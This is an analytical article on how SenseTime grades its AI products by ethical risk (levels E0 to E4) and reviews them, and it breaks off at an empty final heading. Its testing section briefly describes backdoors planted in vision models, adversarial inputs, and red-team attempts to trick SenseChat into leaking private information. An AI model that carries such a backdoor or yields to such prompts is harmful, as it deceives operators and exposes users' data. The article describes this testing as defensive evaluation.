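# How SenseTime classifies the ethical risk of its AI products and reviews them

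## SenseTime and the committee behind the reviews

SenseTime is a Chinese artificial intelligence company that sells face recognition, other computer vision and, increasingly, generative AI. It says it grades each of its AI products by ethical risk, on a five-step scale from E0 (no risk) to E4 (prohibited). Staff review a product when a team proposes it, again before release, and sometimes after it goes on sale. The company's internal AI Ethics and Governance Committee is in charge of this work.

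Nearly all the public information about this process comes from SenseTime's own documents, most of them in Chinese. The fullest current description is SenseTime's *商汤科技AI伦理与治理* (2025), a December 2025 handbook labelled "publicity handbook" on its cover. These documents are good evidence of how the company has designed its reviews, but much weaker evidence of how the reviews go in practice.

SenseTime was founded in October 2014 and has traded on the Hong Kong stock exchange since 30 December 2021. It became known for face recognition, which later led the US to sanction it. SenseTime's *2025 年可持續發展報告* (2026), its sustainability report for 2025, puts its share of the Chinese computer vision market at 22.8%, the largest of any firm for the ninth year running. Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Dubai and Singapore use SenseFoundry, its computer vision platform for running cities. Other products read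 chest scans, stop a car when the driver seems unwell, or turn a one-minute video of a real person into a digital presenter. Most of the company's revenue now comes from generative AI, which brought in 79.9% in the first half of 2026, compared with about 17% from computer vision, according to SenseTime's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

Face recognition systems can identify people who never agreed to it, and video generators can make real people appear to say things they never said. SenseTime's 2022 white paper on AI governance, *“平衡发展”的人工智能治理白皮书*, lists public concern about the misuse of biometric recognition and synthetic media, and about the fairness of automated decisions. In *AI ethics*, an essay on the company's website, co-founder and chief executive Xu Li calls removing all bias unrealistic, because algorithms learn from data that human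 prejudice and past inequity have already skewed.

In the white paper, SenseTime also argues, more defensively, that some users mistake a passing technical problem for a lasting ethical one, as when a newly installed system recognises people poorly and they take this for discrimination. That may sometimes be right, but if the failures fall mostly on one group of people, the problem is both technical and discriminatory, and SenseTime decides which label to use.

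### From a case library to a graded review

In 2019 SenseTime started an internal library of AI ethics cases from around the world, both good and bad. The library held more than a hundred cases by the time SenseTime published *平衡发展的 AI 伦理观* (2021), a report on sustainable AI. The company says it based its view of risk on these cases, and it sorts the risks by source. Data can leak or be of poor quality. Algorithms can reach decisions that nobody can predict or explain, and attackers can tamper with the algorithms. Discrimination, manipulation of users, and damage to jobs and competition come from how people manage and apply the technology.

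SenseTime then set up the committee in January 2020. In a practice report of November 2022, it describes this as partly a response to national policy. The central authorities had published a plan for a national science and technology ethics committee in July 2019 and formed that body in October. The company was also acting on its own reading of the cases.

According to the practice report, SenseTime set up a review mechanism covering all its products in 2021. That year it also introduced the indicator system, which is a three-layer list of ethical criteria, and began work on an online system for handling reviews. In 2022 the company introduced the levels E0 to E4, set up a risk review group, and appointed risk contacts. It also began separate ethics courses for managers, for product and research staff, and for sales staff.

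Generative AI then changed the committee's focus. The committee devoted its annual report for 2023, *日日新，思无邪* (2024), to the ethics of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that chatbots and image generators run on. By December 2025, SenseTime's internal rules included a set on the safety of large models, with its own review templates.

SenseTime's documents give different dates for its ethics reviews and principles. The handbook's timeline lists ethics reviews across a product's whole life in an entry that starts in 2019, but the earlier practice report dates them to 2021. According to the timeline, the company also published principles much like its present ones in 2017. Yet *AI 可持续发展白皮书暨智能产业生态联盟倡议书* (2020), an early SenseTime code of ethics, sets out different principles under four headings: ethics, public benefit, industry and trustworthiness. The 2022 white paper dates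 the formal adoption of the current outlook to 2021. Most likely, the company was collecting cases and discussing values before 2020, and began reviewing products systematically with the 2021 mechanism.

### The principles, and Xu's argument about timing

SenseTime now works from three principles, which it groups under the phrase "balanced development":

- **People first:** developers should look for moral common ground between cultures, protect human rights and privacy, and apply technology without bias.
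- **Controllable technology:** humans develop AI, AI serves humans and stays under their control, and the humans in control bear the ethical responsibility for its use.
- **Sustainable development:** AI should support lasting social, economic, cultural and environmental progress, with open cooperation and new forms of governance.

These principles are broad, and the meaning of one has changed. In its 2021 report, SenseTime used "controllable technology" to mean compliance and data protection and, even more, the country's independent control of core technology. It cited the testing of Chinese-made AI chips as an example of the principle. The 2022 and 2025 definitions mention only human control. Such loose wording gives a reviewer little help in assessing a face recognition product, which is one reason the company needed the more detailed indicator system.

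In the 2022 white paper, Xu explains why a company should govern itself before the law requires it. AI is at an early stage, and the businesses around it are still taking shape. Governing too early may therefore hold the technology back, but waiting too long may mean acting only after a disaster, when governance also costs more. Xu concludes that development and governance have to proceed together, and the white paper compares them to the engine and steering wheel of a car. Yang Fan, another co-founder, adds that companies should think and act one step ahead on governance and compliance.

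This is hard to disagree with because it is vague. Xu doesn't explain how to tell "too early" from "in time", and a company that sells AI has an obvious interest in the answer. In the same white paper, SenseTime asks policymakers to leave the industry a fairly relaxed environment. Internal review suits Xu's argument because the company can start it before regulators act and change it as products change, but it also leaves the company to judge its own timing.

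### Who sits on the committee

The committee began with six members, of whom four were senior SenseTime executives and two were outside academics who specialise in AI ethics. The company requires outsiders to hold at least a third of the seats, so two was the minimum.

The committee answers to the group's board. It sets the company's ethics strategy and policies, and its routine duties include reviewing products, training staff, joint research and work on technical standards. A secretariat handles its daily business, and an executive working group and a group of expert advisers support it. In the 2025 handbook, the structure has three tiers. The chair and members make the major decisions, the secretariat coordinates, and specialist working groups carry out projects and develop tools.

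On paper, SenseTime can use a review to reject a proposed product, halt one in development, or withdraw one already on sale. Both the 2021 report and the handbook give this power to the company in general ("we" in the report, "the enterprise" in the handbook), and neither specifies who makes the final decision when the committee and a business unit disagree.

The committee's current membership is only partly public. Zhang Wang, a vice president, chaired the committee in 2022 and signed the December 2025 handbook as its chair. The 2022 white paper also identifies Yang Fan as a member, and SenseTime's *Annual Report 2025* lists Yang as an executive director. SenseTime's current ethics page, *AI Ethics and Governance*, describes the kinds of people who serve but doesn't give their names or the number of seats. The four-to-two split is therefore well supported up to November 2022, when the practice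 report repeated it, but is an assumption for 2026.

Professors Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Ji Weidong of Shanghai Jiao Tong University head the list of people who guided the November 2022 practice report, but this does not show that either of them held one of the committee's outside seats. Xue is also an independent non-executive director of SenseTime and chairs the board's corporate governance committee. The board has delegated oversight of environmental, social and governance matters to that committee, and SenseTime's strategy for these matters includes AI ethics.

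### How independent the committee can be

Besides the one-third rule, SenseTime bars outside members from holding any other post at the company and from having any relationship with the company or fellow members that could interfere with their independent judgement. Separate rules require outside members to give independent opinions on major decisions about ethics strategy, on the committee's own development plans, on the appointment and removal of expert advisers, and on anything else that the law or the company's articles require.

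Approving a particular product is not among the matters the company lists for those opinions. It is one of the committee's routine duties, where the outsiders are in a minority. Nominations are another weak point, because executives can propose the people who are supposed to check them. According to SenseTime's ethics page, either the board or any two internal members can nominate an outsider. Appealing to the board would not change the balance much, because five of its nine directors, including Yang, are executives.

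The published definition of an outside member leaves it unclear whether a professor whose department works with SenseTime would qualify. In 2021 the company had ten joint research projects under way with universities and research institutes, including seven with Shanghai Jiao Tong University and two with Tsinghua. Chinese AI ethics is a small field, so some overlap is probably unavoidable.

Having executives on the committee is defensible. The 2022 white paper gives two reasons why ethics work fails inside companies: business teams see no short-term gain in it and neglect it, and its duties overlap with those of departments that already handle security and data. A vice president has the authority to stop a product team, which a visiting professor lacks. But the same executives are responsible for the company's growth, and when a risky product is also profitable, the outside members can object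 but not block it, at least if the committee decides by simple majority. The committee's charter sets its rules of procedure, but SenseTime's handbook describes the charter in only one line. On the published evidence, the committee looks more like senior management control with outside advice than independent oversight.

The six members probably take part in day-to-day reviews only rarely. The risk review group that SenseTime set up in 2022 manages the graded reviews from a product's design through its operation, and the risk contacts link front-line business staff with decision-makers. In its handbook, SenseTime calls the reviewers the "ethics side" and those who propose a product the "business side". The risk review group is presumably at least part of the ethics side.

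A separate committee on data security and personal information assesses products that handle personal data, and a working group on algorithm safety grades and registers algorithms. The E0 to E4 review covers the remaining risk, which comes from how people apply a product. When the algorithm group grades an algorithm, it considers the product's ethical risk level among other factors.

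## The five risk levels and how a product is graded

A product team describes its product on a self-check list, and the ethics side then assigns a level from E0 to E4. In its white paper on AI governance, SenseTime (2022) bases the level on how far a product affects five interests: the safety of the final product, personal rights, fair markets, public safety and ecological safety. The white paper doesn't define these interests. SenseTime probably specifies "final" because its software often becomes part of another company's product, such as a car.

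| Level | Name | Definition in the 2022 white paper |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | No risk | Contains no machine learning algorithm and has no AI function |
| E1 | Low risk | Has no evident effect on the five interests |
| E2 | Medium risk | Has an indirect or potentially important effect on them |
| E3 | High risk | Bears directly on them |
| E4 | Prohibited | Departs from SenseTime's ethical principles or breaks laws and regulations |

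The E3 definition joins the five interests with "and", but presumably one is enough, since hardly any product directly affects all five. In the Chinese text, the two conditions for E4 are separated only by a list comma, which could mean "and" or "or". "Or" makes more sense, because otherwise an illegal product that fit the company's principles would escape the ban. In one passage of the 2025 handbook, SenseTime calls E4 "high risk", which was the 2022 name for E3. This looks like a slip, because SenseTime tells teams in the same passage to redesign or abandon E4 products.

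In its November 2022 practice report, SenseTime says it developed the five levels by studying Chinese and foreign grading schemes, which it doesn't name, and then considering conditions in China and its own experience. In its English announcement of the white paper, SenseTime (2022) leaves out the five levels and presents a four-step scale from "functional" to "trustworthy", which ranks the aims of AI governance and does not grade products.

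### The indicator system

The indicator system is a year older than the five risk levels. Its top layer is the three principles, and below them are 11 criteria: freedom from bias, privacy protection, doing good, respect for human rights, transparency and explainability, reliability, verifiability, data governance, accountability, legal compliance, and sustainable development.

SenseTime's 2021 report lists the 36 items in the bottom layer, each a label of a few Chinese characters. Several deal with bias, including "dataset representativeness", "unbiased algorithm" and "needs of special groups". "Explicit consent" and "minimal processing" concern privacy. Others are closer to engineering, such as "reproducibility", "anomaly location" and "stop mechanism", or to management, such as "definition of responsibility".

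Some of the 36 items help a reviewer much more than others. Anyone can check for explicit consent by looking at the sign-up screen. "Technology for good" is hardly more specific than the principle it falls under. Four items give only a scale (region and country, city, company, product) and not what to measure.

The published labels don't support SenseTime's description of the system, in its handbook, as a set of quantitative indicators that frees ethics governance from individual judgement. Dataset representativeness could be expressed as a number, such as the largest gap between a group's share of the training images and its share of the people who will use the product. But someone would first have to choose the groups and decide how large a gap to accept, and the handbook specifies neither the groups nor the acceptable gap.

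It is also unclear how the 36 items relate to the five levels. None of the items mentions competition or markets, although fair markets are one of the five interests. Explainability is one of the 11 criteria but has no obvious counterpart among the interests. A plausible reading is that the levels measure what is at stake and the items measure how well the team has dealt with it. A face-recognition product with excellent consent procedures would then still be E3, because it bears directly on personal rights. In the practice report, SenseTime says the detailed items help it assess accurately whether a given concern, such as privacy, presents a risk. This fits the reading above, since assessing each concern separately does not produce an overall level.

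### The 2021 risk model

The 2021 report also contains a step-by-step model for managing a product's ethical risks. A metro gate that recognises passengers' faces and charges their accounts can serve as a hypothetical example.

1. **Set the scope.** The company fixes its criteria, the boundaries of the assessment, and who is responsible. For the gate, it would have to decide whether to assess only the camera or also the payment accounts and the database of faces.
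2. **Identify the risks.** This means listing assets, threats, weaknesses, existing controls and consequences. The stored faces are an asset. Somebody holding up a photograph of another passenger is a threat, and a camera that cannot tell a photograph from a person is a weakness. A check for a live face is a control. If it fails, the wrong passenger pays.
3. **Estimate consequence and likelihood.** A wrong fare is a small loss that the operator can refund, but a stolen face database is serious and very hard to undo.
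4. **Evaluate the risks,** by qualitative or quantitative methods. A first decision point follows, at which the company asks whether the assessment meets its requirements. If not, the work presumably goes back to an earlier step.
5. **Treat the risks.** There are four options. The company could reduce the risk with a better live-face check, or retain it by tolerating a few wrong fares and refunding them. It could avoid the risk by not offering face payment to children, or transfer it through insurance.
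6. **Accept what remains,** after a second decision point on whether the treatment is good enough.

Communication about the risks, and monitoring of them, continue throughout.

The third step is harder than it looks, because a reviewer who estimates likelihood has to know what an error rate measures. SenseTime supplied real gates of this kind to the Chengdu metro, and in the 2021 report it gives its algorithm's false recognition rate as one in a million but doesn't specify a million of what. Mistakes are very rare if the rate applies to each passage through a gate, but much more common if it applies to each comparison between two faces, because the system searches a whole database. In that case, a stranger compared with 100,000 registered passengers would have roughly a 10% chance of matching at least one of them, assuming the comparisons are independent.

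The model's vocabulary comes from information security, and its first step includes setting up an "information security organisational structure". This approach works well for stolen data but less well for discrimination, where there may be no attacker and the people harmed may own none of the "assets". SenseTime tries to widen the model by adding lists of algorithmic and social risks, which range from unfairness and labour competition to "alienation of civilisation". The likelihood of that last risk seems hard to estimate for a product such as a metro gate.

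The model does not produce a grade either. It predates the levels, and it takes into account the likelihood of harm, which is not part of the E3 definition. A product that bears directly on personal rights is E3 even if harm is very unlikely. The text of the 2025 handbook mentions the 2021 indicator system but not this model, so SenseTime may have replaced the model.

### Three invented products

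The following products are illustrations, and the grades are readings of the published definitions, since SenseTime has graded none of them.

A parking-fee program that calculates charges from a fixed table of prices is E0, because it has "no machine learning algorithm" and "no AI function". If the developer adds a neural network that reads number plates, neither phrase applies and the program is no longer E0, even though the charges stay the same.

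A photo filter on a phone finds the user's face in a picture and adds cartoon ears. It uses machine learning to find the face, which rules out E0. E1 fits best because the filter has "no evident effect" on any of the five interests, at least while the pictures stay on the phone. If the company kept them to train other models, the effect on personal rights would be "potentially important", and E2 would fit better. Adding a function that puts one person's face on another's body would move the app towards E3, because a convincing fake can directly damage someone's reputation.

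The metro gate is E3 because it affects personal rights "directly". It collects faces, takes money and controls who gets through, and no member of staff checks each decision before it takes effect. The effect on personal rights is enough for this grade, though a gate that stayed shut in a fire would also affect public safety.

Whether the gate could be E4 depends on how the operator uses it. The white paper's design requirements allow processing of sensitive personal information only with explicit consent or in circumstances specified by law. In Chengdu, passengers can choose whether to turn on face payment in the metro's app. If passengers could enter only by scanning their faces, consent would mean little, and a reviewer could reasonably grade the gate E4. SenseTime's 2021 report presents the Chengdu gates as an example of putting people first, but a useful and lawful product can still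 be high-risk.

### How firm the boundaries are

The boundary between E2 and E3 matters most in practice, because reviews become stricter as the level rises. It depends on whether a product's effect is "indirect" or "direct", which can be hard to judge. SenseTime's chest-scan software, for example, marks suspicious areas and a doctor writes the report, so its effect on the patient looks indirect. But SenseTime also describes a hospital in Qingdao where doctors using the software issued reports for 120 people in 20 minutes, or one every ten seconds. At that speed a doctor has little time to disagree with the software's findings, so its effect seems closer to direct.

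Whether a product affects people directly is also a poor measure of how seriously it affects them. SenseTime introduces the levels as a ranking by degree of effect, but the definition of E3 sets no minimum degree. Read literally, it covers the cartoon-ear filter, because the filter directly processes a face. A system that helps a city decide where to send its inspectors might affect far more people, and more seriously, yet qualify only as E2 because officials make the final decision. Reviewers presumably ignore trivial direct effects, which is sensible, but this means they are judging severity even though the definitions don't mention it.

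The white paper ends with a case study of ethical product design, a chess-playing robot for the home with a camera and a mechanical arm. SenseTime explains at length how the robot helps children and brings families together, but doesn't give its risk level. The arm moves close to children, which arguably bears directly on product safety and would make the robot E3. Someone who thinks of it mainly as a board game might choose E1. Stating the level could have resolved some of the uncertainty about grading.

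E4 has a different weakness. The legal half of its definition is as clear as the law, but the other half depends on principles broad enough to cover almost anything. "People first", for example, includes applying technology without bias. Xu himself calls removing all bias unrealistic, so a strict reading would prohibit much of what SenseTime sells. Reviewers must therefore decide how much bias departs from the principle, without guidance from the definition.

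E0 is the only level that depends on a product's technology instead of the harm it could do. A program that turns people away because their names are on a fixed list could seriously damage their rights, but it would be graded "no risk" if it used no machine learning and had nothing that counts as an AI function. Excluding such a program from the review is reasonable, because the committee exists to review AI and a separate committee assesses products that handle personal data. But "outside this review" would be a more accurate name for E0, and SenseTime would do well to rename it.

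The five levels suit a product with one job, such as a gate, but are harder to apply to generative AI. A chatbot may write a joke for one person and advise the next about chest pain, so its typical use might suggest E1 and its most dangerous use E3. In its 2023 report on foundation models, SenseTime acknowledges that open-ended tasks make the possible extent of risk theoretically unlimited and assessment standards harder to define. It also warns that a foundation model's flaws spread to the products built on it, which is an argument for grading the model by its riskiest likely use. The report doesn't mention E0 to E4, although SenseTime had introduced them the year before. The 2025 handbook still lists lagging assessment standards as an unsolved problem, particularly for false information and for prompts designed to draw out harmful answers.

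### What SenseTime has not published

Written thresholds would settle many of these cases, but the texts of the 2021 report, the white paper, the practice report, the 2023 report and the 2025 handbook contain none. They also give no weights for the 36 items, no rule for turning them into a level, and no count of products at each level. The white paper and the practice report each include a chart titled as the "assessment standard" for the grades, but SenseTime doesn't explain the chart in either text. The company's internal guidelines for product ethics reviews, which the white paper names, may contain a fuller rule.

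SenseTime might worry that product teams would tailor their answers if they knew the thresholds, but that would be a reason to withhold them from its own staff, who fill in the forms, more than from the public. SenseTime could more easily release the number of products at each level, which would show whether E3 is rare or normal for face recognition. The 10% rejection rate that SenseTime reported in 2021 predates the levels, so it cannot be read as the share of products graded E4.

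### Comparison with the EU AI Act

In the handbook, SenseTime cites the EU AI Act among its international references. It describes the Act as a law that manages AI by risk, with tiers that include prohibited systems and high-risk systems, the latter subject to strict requirements on transparency, explainability, safety and human oversight. E4 looks like the counterpart of the prohibited tier, and E3 of the high-risk tier. SenseTime may have had the European approach in mind, since in the 2022 white paper it credits the European Commission with proposing the first risk-based framework for regulating AI, in February 2020.

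The EU's tiers are law, though, and carry legal liability. SenseTime writes its own definitions, applies them to its own products and can revise them when it likes. On paper, E4 goes beyond a legal ban because it also covers lawful products that depart from the company's principles, but only SenseTime can enforce that part. A European customer could not reliably infer a product's tier under the Act from an E2 grade, and somebody would still have to classify the product under the law.

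## What happens at each review stage, and with which tools

SenseTime runs all three ethics reviews (at the proposal stage, before release and after sale) through the SOC platform, its internal online system. Its 2025 handbook briefly describes the steps and shows them in a flow chart. The business side opens a review ticket at the proposal stage and reopens it for each later review, so the company should be able to trace a product's whole history.

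In its 2022 white paper, SenseTime called its online system the "product ethics risk review platform". The SOC platform probably does the same job today, although the company doesn't explain how the two are related.

### At the proposal stage

The team first fills in the design-stage part of the self-check list. The ethics side uses the answers to set a level from E0 to E4, then sends the team that level and the development-stage review list. If the product is E4, the team has to change its design or drop it.

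A good self-check of the hypothetical metro payment gate, which would be E3, would have to disclose how the system stores and searches faces. Describing only the camera on the gate would leave out most of the privacy risk. SenseTime's real gates in Chengdu predate the levels, and the company doesn't say whether it reviewed them, but its 2021 report describes how they worked. The system kept faces in two places, a database of regular passengers for each station and a complete database on a central server, and searched both at once. It took less than 200 milliseconds to capture a face, find a match and take the payment.

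The grade therefore depends heavily on what the team writes. SenseTime doesn't mention a demonstration or interview at this stage that might reveal something the team missed. Even an honest team may not know something important, such as how long the metro operator plans to keep the face data.

A well-designed form would include a question about this, but SenseTime doesn't reproduce either list in the handbook, its 2021 report, its 2022 white paper and practice report, its 2023 report on foundation models, or the ethics chapter of its 2025 sustainability report. The handbook does give the review's three main concerns: safety and individual rights, effects on the public, and compliance with the law. It also contains design principles that the lists presumably draw on. Most of these overlap with the indicator system, but respect for intellectual property appears only in the principles.

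### Before release

Once the product is ready, the team reopens the ticket and answers the development-stage review list. The ethics side reviews the answers, returns comments, and either approves the product or sends it back. If the product is sent back, the team must fix the problem or supply more information before a second review. According to SenseTime's 2025 sustainability report, a team can start the release process only after the product has passed.

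For the gate, the list would probably cover how passengers give and withdraw consent, and whether they can pay in some other way. In the white paper, SenseTime also requires that people can stop a product and take over when it fails, so the team would need to show that station staff can open the gate by hand. If the team explained that passengers could turn off face payment in the app, but not whether the operator would then delete their face data, the ethics side should send the product back.

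The second review achieves more when reviewers demand stronger evidence. The team could answer the deletion question with one reassuring sentence, or it could run a test by deleting a passenger's account and searching both databases for the face. SenseTime writes only that the team "provides information" and doesn't specify what counts as proof.

### After the sale

The ethics side follows up on every E3 product and on some E2 products, which it picks at random or because they need special attention. The business side supplies documents or arranges enquiries with customers and users. The ethics side then checks the product's compliance and either closes the ticket or asks for changes. SenseTime says it also uses what it learns to update its assessment standards.

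The gate is an E3 product, so it would always get a follow-up. This would be the ethics side's first chance to see how passengers use it. For example, staff might be steering everyone towards the face lanes because they move faster, which would make consent less free than it had seemed. But the operator runs the station, so SenseTime would need its cooperation to find out. In Chengdu there was also a partner company, Zhiyuanhui, which built the passenger service platform with SenseTime.

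The business side knows the customer, so it can practically arrange the enquiries, but this also gives the product team some influence over whom the reviewers hear from. For example, a survey sent through the face-payment app would miss passengers who refused face payment, who would have the most to say about consent.

SenseTime doesn't say how soon after the sale a follow-up takes place, or how often the ethics side repeats it. The coverage also seems narrower than in 2022, when SenseTime wrote that all its AI products needed a review at proposal, at release and in operation. Under the 2025 process, E1 products get no routine follow-up, which is reasonable as long as they stay the same. But the cartoon-ear filter, for example, could enter the market as E1 and gain its face-swapping function in an update a year later. In a 2021 report, SenseTime said that its reviews extended to later versions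 of a product, but neither that report nor the handbook specifies which changes require a new grade.

### How the level affects the review

SenseTime has given three slightly different descriptions of how it treats each level. The first two columns below come from the handbook, and the third comes from the sustainability report that SenseTime published in 2026.

| Level | Handbook, main text | Handbook, flow chart | 2025 sustainability report |
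|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | Not specified | No release review | No ethics review |
| E1 | Self-check | Release review | Mainly self-check |
| E2 | Spot check | Release review, then follow-up for some products | Special assessment |
| E3 | Review throughout | Release review, then follow-up for all products | Strict review throughout |
| E4 | Redesign or drop | Redesign or drop | Complete ban |

The main text and the flow chart conflict mainly over E1 and E2 products. Taken literally, the main text allows an E1 product to go on sale on its own team's word, and an E2 product may not be reviewed unless the ethics side chooses it. In the flow chart, both appear to need approval before release, as E3 products do.

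Most likely, every product rated E1 or higher goes through the release step, but reviewers examine some more closely than others. For E1 they may largely accept the team's answers, and the "spot check" for E2 may refer to the follow-up after sale. The "special assessment" in the newer report would then be the release review of an E2 product. This reading fits all three descriptions, but SenseTime doesn't confirm it in the handbook or elsewhere.

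### The separate checks on data and algorithms

Besides the ethics review, a product may have to pass separate checks on personal data and algorithms, each with its own internal rules. SenseTime's web page *Integrity and Compliance* (2023) lists an "Impact Assessment Specification of Personal Information and Privacy Data" and an "Algorithm Security Specification".

The privacy impact assessment applies to any product that obtains, stores, transmits or processes personal information. It is meant to ensure that the product protects this information by default. While building a product, developers also work through a privacy checklist that limits the collection, use, sharing and storage of data to what a stated purpose requires. By 2021, SenseTime required every product to pass a privacy assessment and a security test before launch or delivery.

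When assessing the gate, reviewers should ask why the system needs a database at each station as well as a central one. Speed is a legitimate reason, since searching a small set of regular passengers is quicker, but keeping a second copy of their face data adds to the risk of theft. Some answers would have to come from the customer. In 2021, SenseTime required customers to confirm that they had obtained their data lawfully and that end users had agreed to the stated purpose. This confirmation helps establish who is responsible if something goes wrong, but it doesn't prove that passengers understood what they agreed to.

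In the algorithm check, the working group first classifies and registers each algorithm. According to SenseTime's white paper, the classification depends on the product's ethical risk level; the type, quality, importance and storage of the data; the setting in which the algorithm works; the number of users; and how strongly the algorithm influences their behaviour. The group then assesses the algorithm's security, looking at technical limits, design, software defects, data security, and the software framework it runs on.

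This order makes sense because the group needs to know about the product before it can classify the algorithm. A face-matching algorithm may be harmless when it sorts holiday photos and risky when it controls a gate. SenseTime doesn't say whether the ethics reviewers see the results of the two checks before they approve a release, and neither check appears in the handbook's flow chart. If they don't see the results, a reviewer could approve the gate's consent screen without knowing that a printed photograph can fool the camera.

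### How SenseTime tests its models

SenseTime tests its computer vision models for accuracy and resistance to attack. The accuracy tests cover general algorithms, such as face and number plate recognition, and specialised ones for places such as stations. In 2021, SenseTime reported that its computing platform supported 108 types of algorithm, with 87 evaluation schemes and 1,279 test datasets.

Two standard measures are precision and recall. For the gate, precision is the share of the system's matches that are correct, and recall is the share of registered passengers it recognises. Improving one usually worsens the other. With a stricter matching threshold, fewer people pay for somebody else's journey, but more registered passengers get stuck at the gate. The tests can measure both errors, but someone still has to decide which is worse.

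SenseTime also claimed in 2021 that such testing makes an algorithm's results completely predictable and controllable. No test can do that for a system that processes new faces in new lighting every day. Testing on a large set can measure how often the system fails under the conditions in that set.

The resistance tests run on what SenseTime calls a model check-up platform. Engineers try several kinds of attack:

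- **Adversarial inputs** are images that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake. The platform covers attackers who know how the model works inside, and others who can only submit images and watch the results. It also covers physical objects, which for a gate might include a pair of glasses with a misleading pattern.
- **Backdoors** are hidden triggers that someone has planted in a model, often through its training data. A gate with a backdoor might accept anyone who wears a particular sticker.
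- **Inference and inversion attacks** try to extract information about the training data, such as whether it included a certain person or what that person's face looks like.

The platform scores the model and checks whether it meets its design requirements. If it doesn't, engineers can run a repair module or put an "AI firewall" in front of the model to filter out suspicious inputs, or do both. Before release, they test the model again on a dataset defined for the product, and people also try it by hand. SenseTime doesn't say in the white paper who chooses that dataset. If the product team does, it is helping to set the test for its own product, and a dataset with too few elderly passengers could hide a serious weakness in the gate.

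The attack measures that SenseTime named in 2022 didn't include fairness. By July 2023, when it published its report on foundation models, SenseTime listed fairness and explainability among the platform's tests. A fairness test normally compares error rates between groups of people, and an explainability test is meant to identify what led the model to its answer. The addition is welcome, but SenseTime again doesn't specify which groups it compares or how large a gap it accepts.

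### What generative AI added

In 2023, SenseTime made the platform part of SenseTrust, a set of tools that it uses and offers to other companies. SenseTrust can remove identifying details from training data, check the data for tampering, and detect fake images of people. For large generative models, SenseTime built a separate test set of about a million items covering ethics, safety and ability.

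SenseTrust also adds invisible watermarks to generated content. SenseTime says that its image and digital-presenter products use these watermarks, and that it can recover them with more than 99% accuracy even after someone crops or compresses the file. This should help the company trace a fake video to its source. But reading the watermark requires a special decoder and a secret key, so members of the public can't use it to check a video. SenseTime also uses visible labels, which are more useful to viewers but usually easier to remove.

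The company launched SenseNova, its family of large models, in April 2023, and by July it had tested five of the products built on it. SenseChat, its chatbot, and SenseMirage, which turns text into pictures, went through four kinds of test:

- **Accuracy:** People scored SenseChat's answers for qualities such as relevance and readability, and looked for errors of fact and logic. For SenseMirage, testers measured picture quality and how well each picture matched its description.
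- **Robustness:** Testers reworded SenseChat's questions and added irrelevant or leading hints to see whether the answers stayed consistent. They gave SenseMirage meaningless or very long descriptions.
- **Safety:** Testers gave both products politically and ethically sensitive inputs and judged what came back.
- **Privacy:** Testers tried to trick SenseChat into revealing private information. They fed SenseMirage descriptions from its training data to see whether it would reproduce the original pictures.

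"Safety" here covers both refusing to help with fraud, which protects people, and avoiding political subjects, which may only protect the chatbot's maker from the authorities. SenseTime doesn't explain what it counted as a good answer to a politically sensitive question, so a high safety score could partly measure how well the model follows Chinese censorship. An outside reader would need separate scores for the two kinds of safety to tell whether it does.

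The tests of the other three products were narrower. For SenseAvatar, which makes digital presenters from videos of real people, SenseTime describes tests of accuracy (whether the mouth and face moved correctly), robustness, and privacy (data security). None of these tests addresses the most obvious danger, that someone uploads a video of another person without permission, and a more accurate avatar makes that danger worse. The ethics review may have dealt with it, but SenseTime doesn't say so. SenseTime describes no separate privacy test for its two tools that generate 3D scenes and objects, although it counted data protection under safety for the scene generator.

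SenseTime concluded that SenseNova handled risk rather well compared with the main similar models worldwide. It didn't name those models, and it gave the results only to selected parties, "for security reasons". SenseTime has good reason to keep successful attack prompts secret, since others could copy them. It has much less reason to withhold overall failure rates, which would be very useful to customers but of little use to attackers.

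The company also used the results to train the models. This is a sensible way to fix faults, but it makes the same questions less useful for the next test, because a model may learn to handle them without becoming safer in general. SenseTime promised to keep testing the products, which were then open only to invited users.

These tests are more than three years old and are weak evidence about the models SenseTime sells today. The company's newer rules on large-model safety set "red lines" for data compliance and content. In its handbook, SenseTime describes these rules in one line. It doesn't reproduce their review template or explain whether a team with a generative product fills in the template in addition to the two ordinary lists or instead of them.

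SenseTime released a newer model, SenseNova V6.5, in 2025. In its sustainability report for that year, SenseTime says the Pro version came first in China and second in the world in SuperCLUE-VLM, a ranking of models that work with images and text. It also reports that SenseNova received the top grade, 4+, in a "trustworthy AI" assessment of multimodal models by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. It doesn't say what the assessment measured. The report's chapter on AI ethics contains no safety test results for V6.5 or any other model.

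## What the reviews have stopped, and what outsiders can check

SenseTime published its main result in a November 2021 report. The company said it had reviewed every new product proposal since the reviews began and had rejected 10% of them on ethical grounds. It didn't say how many proposals it had reviewed or rejected, name the rejected ones, or explain what was wrong with them.

The period is also unclear, because SenseTime counts from "the date of release" without specifying what it released. If it means the review mechanism that its practice report dates to 2021, the figure covers eleven months at most. If it means the earlier reviews, which began in 2019 according to the handbook's timeline, the figure could cover almost three years. Either way, the figure leaves out products that were already on sale or in development, which are the hardest to stop because they have customers and a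 budget.

SenseTime also planned to have an outside firm, "BV" (probably Bureau Veritas), check the whole report and issue an independent opinion. The published version still lists this as "planned", so it doesn't show that anyone audited the 10% figure.

### Why a rejection rate doesn't show strictness

Two companies that each reject ten of 100 proposals can both report a 10% rejection rate, even if their reviewers perform very differently. If 30 of the first company's proposals are unacceptable, its reviewers have let at least 20 bad ones through. The second company's reviewers might have received only eight unacceptable proposals and rejected them all, along with two harmless ones.

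The rejection rate also depends on how teams respond to the reviews. If reviewers are known to be strict, teams may stop proposing risky products, and the rate would fall because the process is working. A rising rate could mean stricter reviewers or riskier proposals. The rate also depends on what counts as a rejection. Under the current process, a team whose product is graded E4 (prohibited) can redesign it instead of dropping it. A proposal resubmitted a month later with one feature removed might count as a rejection, an approval or both.

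The 10% also covers only proposals, which are the easiest to refuse. SenseTime says it can also halt a product in development or withdraw one from sale, but it gives no example or count of either in its 2022 white paper or its 2025 handbook. The handbook's flow chart has no branch for either. The company may well have a separate procedure for stopping a product outright, but in the chart, a team may have to give one up only if it is graded E4 at the start.

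SenseTime didn't update the 10% figure in either the white paper or the handbook. In the highlights of its sustainability report for 2025, it instead sums up its ethics work by saying it has helped draft more than 80 standards related to AI ethics. That is real work, but it doesn't show whether SenseTime has ever refused a product.

### Two projects that SenseTime describes

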